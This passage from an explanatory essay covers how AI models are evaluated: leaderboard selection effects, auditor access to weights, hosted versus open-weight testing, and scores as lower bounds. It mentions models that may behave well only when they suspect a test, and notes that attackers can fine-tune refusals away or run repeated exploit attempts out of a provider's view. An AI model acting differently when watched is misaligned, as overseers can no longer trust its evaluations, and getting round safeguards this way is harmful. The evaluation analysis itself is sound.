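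New votes don't help if the developer releases a different version from the one people voted on. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick, but it had earned that score with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which had different weights from the version people could download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Chatbot Arena tested it, while the experimental version had ranked second.

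Chatbot Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customized model, and it updated its policies to put more emphasis on fair and reproducible results. Later that month, Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. The organizers disputed parts of the study. Publishing every score would be more useful than a limit, because readers could then correct for selection themselves. A limit of three would still allow a bias of about 8 points under the assumptions above.

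### What evaluators can do with more access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outsiders can't properly audit a model if they can only send it requests and read its answers. They then have to find failures largely by trial and error. With access to the weights, auditors can calculate which small changes to a request would push the model towards a harmful answer. They can also fine-tune the model to uncover abilities that its refusals hide, and study its internal activity. Casper and colleagues also asked developers to give auditors documentation about training data and methods.

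Evaluators may not need their own copy of the weights for this. Casper and colleagues suggested that a developer could run auditors' programs on its own servers and send back the results, or let auditors work at its offices. The weights would stay private, though the developer would still decide which auditors get access.

| What an outsider wants to do | Ordinary API | Deeper access from the developer | Downloaded weights |
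|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a test | While the snapshot is available | While the developer agrees | At any time, on the same file |
| Measure ability without filters | Usually impossible | Possible if the developer turns them off | Possible |
| Study internal activity | Very little | Depends on the agreement | Possible |
| Fine-tune the model | Sometimes, within the provider's rules | Depends on the agreement | Possible |
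| Test the hosted service's safeguards | Possible | Possible, often with more information | Impossible, because they aren't in the download |
| Recheck a result after the model's retirement | Impossible | Usually impossible | Possible |

By 2026, some evaluators could get a version of a hosted model without its usual safeguards, as AISI did with Astra. This solves one of the problems Casper and colleagues described, since a filter no longer hides what the model can do. But it doesn't give evaluators the weights or let them see the model's internal activity.

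Internal access matters more as models get better at recognizing tests. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can't easily tell whether a model that behaves well on a message-board task would do the same if it didn't suspect a test. Someone who can record and alter the model's internal activity can look for signs of that suspicion, try to suppress them, and run the task again. These methods are still imperfect, and an ordinary API doesn't allow them.

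Privileged access also has a practical weakness, because the developer controls the schedule. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, and the median run took more than 15 hours. If evaluators find a setup error late in the testing period, they may not have time to start again. Other researchers can't repeat the test, because they don't have the pre-release version or permission to use it without safeguards.

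Researchers cannot test a hosted service's safeguards with downloaded weights alone. A laboratory with a perfect copy of Fable's weights could measure the model's hacking ability but would learn nothing about Anthropic's classifiers. To find out what the safeguards let customers do, researchers have to test the product customers use, preferably after every change to its safeguards.

Whether a model is hosted or downloaded matters more once its developer retires it. Suppose someone discovers in 2028 that a popular test from 2026 had errors in its answer key. Researchers can run the corrected test on any open-weight model from 2026 whose files they have kept. They can't ask a retired hosted model new questions, but they can rescore its old answers if somebody saved them.

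Leaderboards can stop testing models even earlier. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models on Chatbot Arena had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the site listed only 47 as retired. The scores of those not listed as retired were based on old requests and opponents, so comparing them with new models' scores had become less reliable. Anyone with an open model's weights could still test it against new opponents elsewhere.

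### Open-weight scores as lower bounds

A capability score for an open-weight model is a lower bound on what people may later get out of it. The developer and outside evaluators test the model with the software and methods they have at the time. Afterwards, anyone can train it further, connect it to better tools, or run it for longer.

Further training can change a model's test scores. In an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models with the same training budget but different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. A user with the right data could therefore double a model's score on one kind of task without making the model better in general. The gains are often much smaller, as OpenAI found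 when it tried to train gpt-oss to hack.

More attempts can help even if the weights stay the same. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 5% of attempts and a program can check automatically whether it works. The chance of at least one success in 60 independent attempts is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

A hosted provider might notice 60 attempts to write the same exploit and close the account, but someone who has downloaded the model can make those attempts on a private computer.

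Capability scores for hosted models are also lower bounds, which is why AISI described its Astra results as a floor. But if a later test produces a higher score, the developer can add a classifier or restrict access only when the model is hosted.

By contrast, if an open-weight model refuses 90% of harmful requests on the day of its release, that is close to the best protection it will offer against a determined attacker, who can train most of the refusals away. A worst-case fine-tuning test gives a more realistic picture of both capability and refusals, but it only raises the lower bound on capability, because a later team may have more money, better data or a method that was unknown when the developer ran its test.

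Evaluators should therefore retest important open-weight models when better tools become available, even if the weights haven't changed. They don't need the developer's permission. AISI could run Kimi K3.1 Pro on Zero Energy in 2028 with that year's best harness, whether or not Moonshot still offers the model.
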